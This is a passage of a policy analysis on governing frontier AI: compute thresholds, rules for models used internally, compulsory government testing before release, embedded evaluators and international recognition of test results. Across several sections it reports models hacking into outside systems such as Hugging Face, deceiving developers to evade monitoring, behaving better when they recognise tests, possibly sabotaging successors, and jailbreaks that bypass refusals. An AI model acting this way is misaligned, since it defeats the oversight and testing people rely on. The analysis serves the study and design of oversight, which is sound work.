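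A threshold based on training cost has a different flaw: as computing gets cheaper, developers can use more of it each year before the rules apply, without anyone deciding to raise the limit. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included such a threshold. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis.

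Companies that modify another developer's model need a separate rule. The European Commission generally treats them as responsible for the new version if they use more than a third of the original training compute, or 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the example model. California's definition depends on the computation a company has used itself, so a modification of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would probably fall under the EU's rules but not California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build applications on others' models are not frontier developers in New York. Removing the safeguards from a model with public weights takes far less computation than any of these rules require.

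The most workable rules would probably require developers to notify a government when a model exceeds a low compute threshold, then use capability tests to determine the developers' further duties. Governments could designate models below the threshold that should also be covered. The EU's law already works roughly this way, and a coalition could adopt the same approach without making every notified model wait for a full government test.

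Whatever definition the coalition chose, it would need a quick way to change it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU's thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary. An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. Its review must consider whether outsiders can verify the definitions and how well they match federal and international thresholds. If every member had to pass a new statute to change the coalition's definition, members'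 definitions would soon differ again.

### Models used only inside a company

A developer may use a model for months before customers can buy it. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic concerned the company's own research. A model that helps write its successor's training code can introduce errors or unwanted behaviour that people then have to find. Thieves can also steal a model before it goes on sale.

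American state laws do cover such models, though mainly by requiring paperwork. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run. It must publish a report on a model only when it "deploys" the model, meaning that it gives outsiders access. But a large developer's safety framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. In New York, the regulator must approve any schedule other than every three months, according to the State Senate's text. None of the three states requires the government to test a model before the developer starts using it.

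The original RAISE bill went further by barring large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it defined deployment to include the developer's own use. It exempted training or developing the model and evaluating frontier models. It was unclear whether those exemptions would have allowed a model to help build its successor. The 2026 amendments replaced both the ban and the definition.

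The EU's duties apply when a company places a model on the European market. The European Commission says this can include internal use, if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that runs a customer-service system would probably be covered, but a model that an American company uses only for research in California probably would not, even if the research leads to a product that Europeans later buy.

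The companies' proposals have a similar gap, because OpenAI's mandatory evaluation and the power to block a model in Anthropic's framework both apply to release. For unreleased models, Anthropic's framework relies mainly on regular reports about a developer's overall risks. If automated research is as dangerous as these companies believe, a coalition should require developers to give notice when they begin a large training run, as the EU does for models intended for its market. It should also require a risk assessment before a developer relies on the model for research.

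A rule covering internal use would be harder to enforce than a rule about sales. A regulator can see when a product goes on sale, but needs access to a company's records to know what its researchers are running. Internal use also has no obvious starting date, because engineers try out partly trained versions throughout development. SB 53 requires large developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but doesn't define "extensively". Governments would have to set a measurable threshold instead, such as the number of staff with access or the share of the company's computing power that the model uses.

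## How government testing before release would work

Government testing of frontier models is voluntary for American developers, and a compulsory procedure has only been proposed. Anthropic (2026) described one version in the framework it released with Amodei's June essay. OpenAI's blueprint contains another, and the principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay go further than both. Together, the three proposals cover most of what would happen to a model like the 400-billion-parameter example between training and sale.

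### Notice and access

A developer would first notify the authority that a covered model is coming. The notice would need only an estimate of training compute, an expected finishing date and an initial view of what the model may be able to do. Its timing matters more than its contents, because an authority notified at the start can reserve chips, choose testers and write new tests during training instead of delaying the sale to do so afterwards. Amodei's November principles, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, call for a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, while OpenAI's blueprint requires an evaluation only before public release.

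Developers also update their models often, so the authority needs a rule for which versions count as new. OpenAI wants the law to set thresholds for re-evaluation. Anthropic's framework requires new documentation when a model is materially more capable than anything the developer has released, or when the developer releases a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. The safeguard condition is useful because changing the filters can make an old model more dangerous without further training.

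Testers then need access, which can mean very different things.

| Access | What testers can learn | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The interface customers use | Whether the finished product refuses dangerous requests | An account and a budget for tokens |
| A version with safeguards removed | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Vetted staff and secure computers |
| Internal documents, logs and staff | How the developer trained and used the model, and whether its controls work | Weeks of work with the company, and confidentiality agreements |

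Testers who have only the customer interface can't tell whether a model is unable to help with a weapon or is able but refuses. The difference matters because users regularly find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around refusals, and a thief with the weights can train the refusals away. Anthropic's framework entitles an outside evaluator to the developer's most capable models, unredacted copies of its latest risk report and reasonable answers to questions. Under the framework, some testers are expected to have versions with safeguards removed, but it does not entitle them to one. A law probably should, at least for the biological and cyber tests.

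Spies could target any outside tester who has access to an unguarded model. The framework would require testers to maintain security in proportion to their access, and the simplest precaution is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and have testers connect remotely. But some of the government's test questions, such as those about nuclear or biological weapons, may be classified, and a developer that hosts the model could read them. OpenAI therefore proposes giving CAISI access to classified computing environments, run by the government or by commercial providers. This would protect the questions, but it would probably require copying the weights to another system. Everyone who runs the classified tests also needs a security clearance, which can take many months to get.

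### Tests in four risk areas

Cyber tests are the most developed, because a computer can check whether a break-in succeeded. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take people about 20 hours. The model finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-defended company network.

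CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, covered safeguards as well as ability. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek had already published the weights, so CAISI didn't need the company's permission to run the test, but the results came too late to affect the release.

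In biological tests, having people perform the real task would be unethical, so testers use questions written by experts or harmless laboratory procedures that need similar skills. They compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Because a laboratory study takes weeks or months, an agency would probably have to run such studies on earlier models and use quicker tests to judge whether a new model is much better.

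To test for loss of control, evaluators give the model a job in a simulated workplace where it could cheat, disable a monitor or copy itself, and watch what it does. To test whether it can automate research, they compare its work with that of skilled engineers, but the more important evidence is how much the developer's own research has sped up. METR needed eleven weeks and a large amount of internal data to estimate that speedup at one company.

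Computing power is not the main constraint. Suppose the example model writes a million tokens each time it attempts a hacking task, and the testers run the task 3,000 times. At the price Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview's output, the runs would cost $375,000. They would use about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1/40,000 of the example model's training compute.

Staff are much scarcer. If six developers each submitted four models a year, and each evaluation occupied a team for eight weeks, the authority would need about four teams working all year. With a dozen specialists per team, it would need roughly 50 people, most of whom AI companies would also like to hire. OpenAI's blueprint suggests letting CAISI recruit quickly and pay competitively, as the American programme that subsidises chip factories was able to do. It also suggests bringing in researchers from industry temporarily. These researchers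 would need rules about which developers' models they could test, since some would expect to return to a competitor.

### The report and the decision

Under Anthropic's framework, the outside evaluator publishes a review of the developer's risk report. The review covers the quality of the reasoning, whether the redactions are justified and whether the evaluator disagrees about the level of risk. The evaluator must keep trade secrets and security matters confidential but can generally publish anything else, including complaints about the developer's behavior during the review. OpenAI would have the developer disclose CAISI's findings and explain how it responded.

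Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could not block a release, so the government would have to rely partly on its influence as a customer. The blueprint would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation.

Anthropic's framework offers options for a stronger agency, which could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
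- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. But the framework, as written, lets a developer release a model without waiting for approval or even an outside review of that model, so the first dangerous model could be on sale before the agency had grounds to act.

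In November Amodei went further, proposing that the government be able to block commercial releases and internal training or use if a model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that this proposal and Amodei's related one for capability thresholds come close to a licence to train.

A government could misuse this power to punish a company it disliked or help a competitor. This is a realistic worry in the United States. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as a "MAGA bogeyman". Anthropic's framework lists several possible safeguards. The agency could be required to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, apply the same standards to all equally capable models, and accept rapid court review. It could also be barred from acting on its own view of the risk and limited to the four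 situations above.

That last restriction is seriously flawed because, if a lenient evaluator reports that a model is safe, the agency can't act on its own contrary evidence unless it can show that the evaluator was unqualified, conflicted or short of time or access. The power to block would depend largely on who chose the evaluator. In his November wording, Amodei asks only for a well-defined administrative process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so young, but still supports the power to block because he thinks it is better than trusting the companies.

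Appeals would have to be quick. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a court took six months, the developer would lose most of the model's commercial value even if it won, but keeping the model on sale in the meantime would expose the public to the risk. For imminent dangers, the framework suggests a temporary order that lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. The judge, and probably the developer's lawyers, would need security clearances to see any classified test results.

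OpenAI proposes a legal deadline after which a developer could release an untested model. This would stop an overworked agency from holding up the industry, but it would also let a government that disliked testing end it by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing any law. The Institute for Security and Technology made the related point that the blueprint presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations and leaves their prerequisites unstated. A better deadline would pause while testers waited for information from the developer, and would allow an extension if early results showed a serious danger.

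### After release

Testing would continue in a looser form after release. Anthropic's framework requires a risk report every six months and a report to the agency within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. These incidents include the theft of weights, catastrophic harm, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

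OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face breach, which hurt nobody. That would depend on how a regulator read the clause about deception, which excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Near misses are some of the most useful evidence a testing body can get, so the definition of a reportable incident should include unauthorised access to an outsider's computers even when it causes no serious harm.

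### What a pass can establish

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get the example model to do something forbidden, and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.0099, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 1%. For a large number of attempts *n* with no successes, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

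A failure rate of just under 1% may be far too high for a product with millions of users. If the model fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Testers would need about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. After release, a million similar requests a day would produce about a thousand daily failures, and a single attacker who kept trying would probably succeed within the first thousand attempts.

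The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 30 prompts and ran each one ten times, the results for each prompt could be so similar that the 300 runs amounted to only 30 independent trials, which would leave a failure rate of almost 10% possible. A regulator should therefore ask how many different situations the testers tried, as well as how many times they ran the model.

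Tests of ability are more informative when the model succeeds. UK AISI's ten attempts leave Mythos Preview's success rate on the simulated network very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. But even one success proved that the model could carry out the whole attack. Ten failures would not have ruled this out, since a better prompt, better software tools or a larger token budget might have let it succeed. Users far outnumber testers and have much longer to find such improvements. Testers should therefore assume that a model is somewhat more capable than its scores indicate, and test it again when new techniques appear.

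A larger problem is that models sometimes recognise tests. Since 2025 developers have reported that models' written reasoning sometimes describes a scenario as artificial, and researchers have found that some models misbehave less when they are more convinced they are being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real situations but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing is only 0.5%, and it has a 22% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If it could not recognise tests, that chance would be less than one in a million. If it recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

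Testers can reduce this effect by building scenarios from real work, reading the model's reasoning, or altering its internal activity so that it is less likely to treat a scenario as a test. They can also study how the model behaves when the developer's staff use it for ordinary tasks. All of these methods except building realistic scenarios require much more access than a customer has.

Because a pass is such limited evidence, it should not protect a developer from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation.

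### Who should do the testing

The proposals rely on three kinds of tester, and Amodei's November principles would allow or require all of them.

| Tester | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Can use classified information and has no commercial stake in the result | Hires slowly and answers to politicians |
| Private testers licensed by government | Can expand faster and specialise | May depend on developers for fees |
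| Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company | Can observe training, internal use and incidents | Need the company's consent unless a law requires access |

Developers who choose and pay private testers will tend to prefer lenient ones. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to grade mortgage securities and many of the highest-rated ones later failed. Anthropic's framework suggests that government license or rate the evaluators, that a common industry fund pay them, and that evaluators wait before taking jobs with developers. An agency could also assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Random assignment is the most valuable of these measures, because evaluators have much less reason to please a developer that can't drop them. OpenAI would have CAISI certify private assessors, who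 would periodically examine developers' security, internal use of models and progress in automating research.

The argument for embedded evaluators is that testing a finished model cannot find some failures. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach as an example. A misaligned model could also sabotage its successor while still in internal use. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound.

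The first test of the idea is at Anthropic, which began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's in October 2026 (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto.

An outside evaluator may be free to publish its conclusions but not all of its evidence. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's study of its research, which began before the embedded team arrived, but METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. This is a reasonable compromise for a voluntary arrangement, but a regulator with the power to block a release would need to see all the evidence.

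Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. The criticism of METR's authority is the strongest, because more money and better conflict rules would not fix it. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the same objection to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have serious government penalties behind them.

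Large consulting firms could solve the staff shortage. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is too large to depend on one developer's fees, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would not welcome a finding that frightened its clients. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

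A legal duty to admit evaluators would stop companies from withdrawing access when they choose, and Amodei's November principles would impose that duty on every frontier company. The most sensible division of labour would be for the agency to run the classified tests and make the decisions, while private testers do most of the remaining work. Developers would have to admit evaluators who report to both the agency and the public.

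### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Testing before release does not stop a developer from using an unreleased model to help design its successor. Amodei's November principles therefore include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The restriction is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Developers could still automate routine work with older models. METR's eleven-week assessment would fit within 90 days but not 60.

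Lifland estimated the effect with a model of AI progress. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain, and applying the wait to every improvement is a generous assumption.

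In the same analysis, Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. A short restriction on how researchers use a new model may therefore slow progress more than a longer delay to one training run.

The words "significantly greater" could let developers avoid the wait by making small improvements. If a wait applied only to models at least 10% better than the last one, a developer could make five improvements of 9% each and end up with a model 54% better without waiting. The law should instead compare each model with the best one that has already completed a wait. Enforcement would also depend on people inside the company, because an outside regulator can't see which model wrote a piece of training code. Even an embedded evaluator would struggle to separate safety research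 from capabilities research, since a better method of training a model to follow instructions often serves both.

Amodei's last principle develops the capability checkpoints of the September essay. It would block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Parekh, Amodei prefers such thresholds to a limit on the computing power used for capabilities research because they reward companies for making models safer. Lifland's group prefers the limit. A limit is easier to measure, while thresholds depend on tests with all the weaknesses described above. The choice therefore depends partly on how much confidence a government has in its testers.

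### What the United States has now

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These gave the institute access to the companies' major new models before and after release. Developers can decline testing, and they can release a model whatever the results.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, did not change this. OpenAI welcomed it as an important step, while Amodei wanted it to require tests for the four main risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

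The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September, asks developers to establish four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems.
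2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The board committee addresses the risk that executives will ignore internal safety warnings. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors might have acted on the warnings if they had heard them directly.

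None of the accord's four layers is a government test. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The accord leaves open the possibility that laws or regulations will eventually follow. For now, the external auditor examines whether a company's controls work and reports the findings to that company's board. A foreign government deciding whether to allow the model in its market would have no right to see those findings.

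## Accepting one another's test results

Most of the proposals would make testing compulsory. If several democracies did this, a developer selling one model in four markets could face four sets of tests. Governments could reduce the duplication by agreeing on common test methods, accepting one another's results, or deciding together whether a model may go on sale.

| Grade of coordination | What stays national | What a country gives up | What a developer saves |
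|---|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | Every test and every decision | Some freedom to design its own tests | Preparing different tools and documents for each authority |
| Mutual recognition of results | The decision on release | Checking everything for itself | Most of the repeated testing |
| Joint decision on release | Enforcement | The final say over its own market | Separate decisions and staggered launches |

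### One model in four markets

Suppose an American developer wants to sell the 400-billion-parameter example model in the United States, the EU, the UK and Japan, and all four require a government test, which none does today. If each test occupies one team for eight weeks and the four authorities don't coordinate, they use 32 team-weeks in total. The launch is delayed by eight weeks if the developer can host all the teams at once, and by more than seven months if it hosts them one at a time.

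If three of the eight weeks go into designing the tests, and the authorities do that work once and share it, the total falls to 23 team-weeks. Sharing the design also makes the results easier to compare. If the model completes a simulated attack in two of ten attempts for the American team and six of ten for the British team, both know that a larger token budget doesn't explain the difference, although chance still could. Each government still makes its own decision.

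Under mutual recognition, CAISI might run the full eight-week test, and the other three authorities might then each spend a week checking its report. That takes 11 team-weeks in total. It saves the developer effort, but the launch comes after nine weeks, a week later than with four simultaneous tests. Each country can also ask for extra tests. Japan would have good reason to want one in Japanese, because safeguards may work differently across languages. An international network of government AI institutes agreed on this in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

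With a joint decision, the developer gets one answer and one launch date, but a refusal shuts it out of all four markets. If every member must approve, Japan alone could keep the model off the American market, but if three votes are enough, the UK might have to admit a model that its own experts consider dangerous.

Governments took a small step towards joint decisions at the 2024 Seoul AI summit by agreeing to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The thresholds would have identified the abilities that pose severe risks unless a developer adds safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that a new declaration signed in Paris more than two years later still contained no shared risk limits.

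Fewer tests also mean fewer chances to catch a mistake. If each of four authorities has an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that all four miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, compared with 20% if everyone relies on one test. Real teams make similar mistakes, particularly when they share methods, so four tests would be less reliable than this suggests. One well-staffed team might also do better than four overstretched ones. A reasonable compromise would be for a second authority to repeat the tests for the most dangerous abilities, which in this example would cut the risk to 4%.

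### What aviation regulators do

The United States and the EU have had a system like this for aircraft since 2011. The authority in the manufacturer's home territory examines the whole design and certifies it. For Boeing that is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and for Airbus it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The other authority then issues its own certificate, a step called validation, without repeating all the work.

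The second authority adjusts its review to the risk. It studies selected items on a new airliner, such as unfamiliar technology or points where the two rulebooks differ. It relies on the first authority's findings for many routine design changes, and it accepts the original approval for some standard parts without issuing another.

The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process in 2017. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The FAA had delegated much of the detailed checking to Boeing employees and never evaluated the final software as a complete system. EASA had largely relied on the FAA. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

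EASA grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did and would not rely on the FAA's judgment of the repairs. It reviewed the design itself, sent its own pilots to fly the modified aircraft, and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA and with some conditions of its own. It also promised to examine future American designs more closely. The agreement remained in force, but there was less trust between the agencies and they duplicated more work.

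EASA could resume its own checks only because it still employed engineers and test pilots who knew how to do them. A country that closed its AI testing team because it trusted CAISI couldn't do the same. The crashes also showed that a foreign authority is exposed to any weakness in the relationship between the home regulator and the manufacturer, including one it can't see.

The comparison with aviation makes AI look easier to regulate than it is, though. Aviation regulators agree that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. AI testers have no comparable target and, as the 300-trial example showed, no way to measure failure rates anywhere near that low. An airliner design also stays in service for decades, while developers replace AI models within months. If something goes wrong, regulators can ground every aircraft of that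 type, but they can't recall model weights that someone has stolen or published.

The politics of aviation and AI also differ. Europe needs American approval for Airbus as much as the United States needs European approval for Boeing, so each side has a reason to treat the other fairly. In AI, recognition would mainly mean other countries accepting American results.

### Joining European law to voluntary testing

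The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer does not need the European Commission's approval before releasing the model.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter calls for developers to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which is not on Amodei's list. It also calls for them to send the Commission a report on each model and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety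 chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't follow the Code must show another way that it complies with the Act.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office has only about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Act also generally exempts testing before release, which left it unclear whether the Commission could act over the Hugging Face breach.

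The American and British testing bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, both test models before release but need the developer's consent. CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or no safeguards, and their agreements allow tests in classified environments.

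The easiest step would be for the Commission to accept a CAISI or UK AISI evaluation as the independent evaluation that the Code asks for. A developer could then submit those results to the Commission instead of commissioning another evaluation. This would not require a treaty, but the Commission would need to know how the testers worked. US or UK recognition of EU evaluations would save little, because neither country requires a test before a model can be sold. A joint decision on release would need new law in the EU, the US and the UK.

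The Commission would also have to trust the American tester, and the White House has made that harder. It finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Boeing's influence over its own certification was a different problem, but a foreign authority would have the same difficulty judging how far outside pressure had shaped the result.

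Private auditors might eventually provide another source of evidence. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Testing bodies can also lose access to models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration reversed the request in October, according to a *Telegraph* report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The stated aim was to secure American systems first, so testing in sequence need not be hostile. But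 even the UK, a close US ally with one of the strongest testing bodies in the world, did not get access to an important model under a voluntary arrangement.

### What governments have said together

Technical cooperation has gone furthest in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and dropped "safety" from the name a year later.

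The network works on common testing methods, and in July 2025 it published its third joint testing exercise, on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The UK AI Security Institute lists participants from every member except the United States. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

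The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the members' first guidance for outside evaluators, completed in 2026. The guidance covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities, keep settings and scoring comparable, and record the results. This is valuable groundwork for recognition, but no member has to use the guidance or accept another's findings. The members may also want different things from it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's role as supporting voluntary standards and advocating for American interests.

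Political leaders have asked for more without promising more. Finland and Norway led one statement in September, and France hosted the signing of another in November.

| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published September 21, 2026 | Signed November 9, published by the Dutch government November 10 |
| Countries | 20: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates | 9: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the UK |
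| Other signatories | European Commission | Companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI |
| Notable absentees | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | US, China, Germany, European Commission, Google, Meta |
| Legal force | None | None |

Published counts of the countries vary. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 names, but one represents the European Commission and two represent Finland, which leaves 20 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21, probably by counting Finland twice.

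The Prime Minister of Canada's version of the Paris declaration, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but leaves out one company, Sakana AI. The extra countries probably signed later, since the declaration was still open to new signatories. The Canadian version also omits "verification" from a list of urgent priorities, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it.

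In the September statement, the leaders ask companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access, but no government promises to pass a law requiring the testing. The leaders also ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

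The Paris signatories made more specific commitments. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and create a public repository for those findings. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Developers also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company could comply without changing much.

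Signatories also committed to ensuring strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". A government could use that wording to adopt another country's standard, but it doesn't have to. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked means of enforcement, which seems fair because it contains no penalties or deadlines.

Neither statement was signed by all four markets in the example. The European Commission signed only the first, the UK and Japan signed only the second, and the United States signed neither. The US government resists international rules, although its Treasury Secretary took part in the Paris talks. The five countries that signed both are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Some signatories, such as Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, are not democracies, so these groups are not an early version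 of the proposed coalition.

### Secrets, staff and expiry dates

An authority needs enough evidence to judge a foreign test result before accepting it, but that evidence may be dangerous to share. A report on biological weapons could reveal which questions the model answered well, and a report on safeguards could explain how to defeat them. If test questions leak, developers can train on them, deliberately or not, which makes later scores meaningless. In an article for the network, Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain their aims and methods openly but withhold sensitive datasets and details of successful jailbreaks.

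Results from classified tests are even harder to accept. American officials may share their evidence with British colleagues under long-standing intelligence agreements, but would probably be slower to share it with EU or Japanese officials, who might receive only a pass or fail and a level of confidence. One remedy would be to let security-cleared reviewers from partner countries read the full results in the United States without taking copies.

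Trade secrets cause a similar problem. A full report may reveal how a company trained its model, and some of the governments receiving it have domestic developers to support. The coalition would need a rule that authorities may use the report only for safety decisions, with penalties for leaks. While testing remains voluntary, a company that doesn't trust the rule can refuse to let CAISI share its results.

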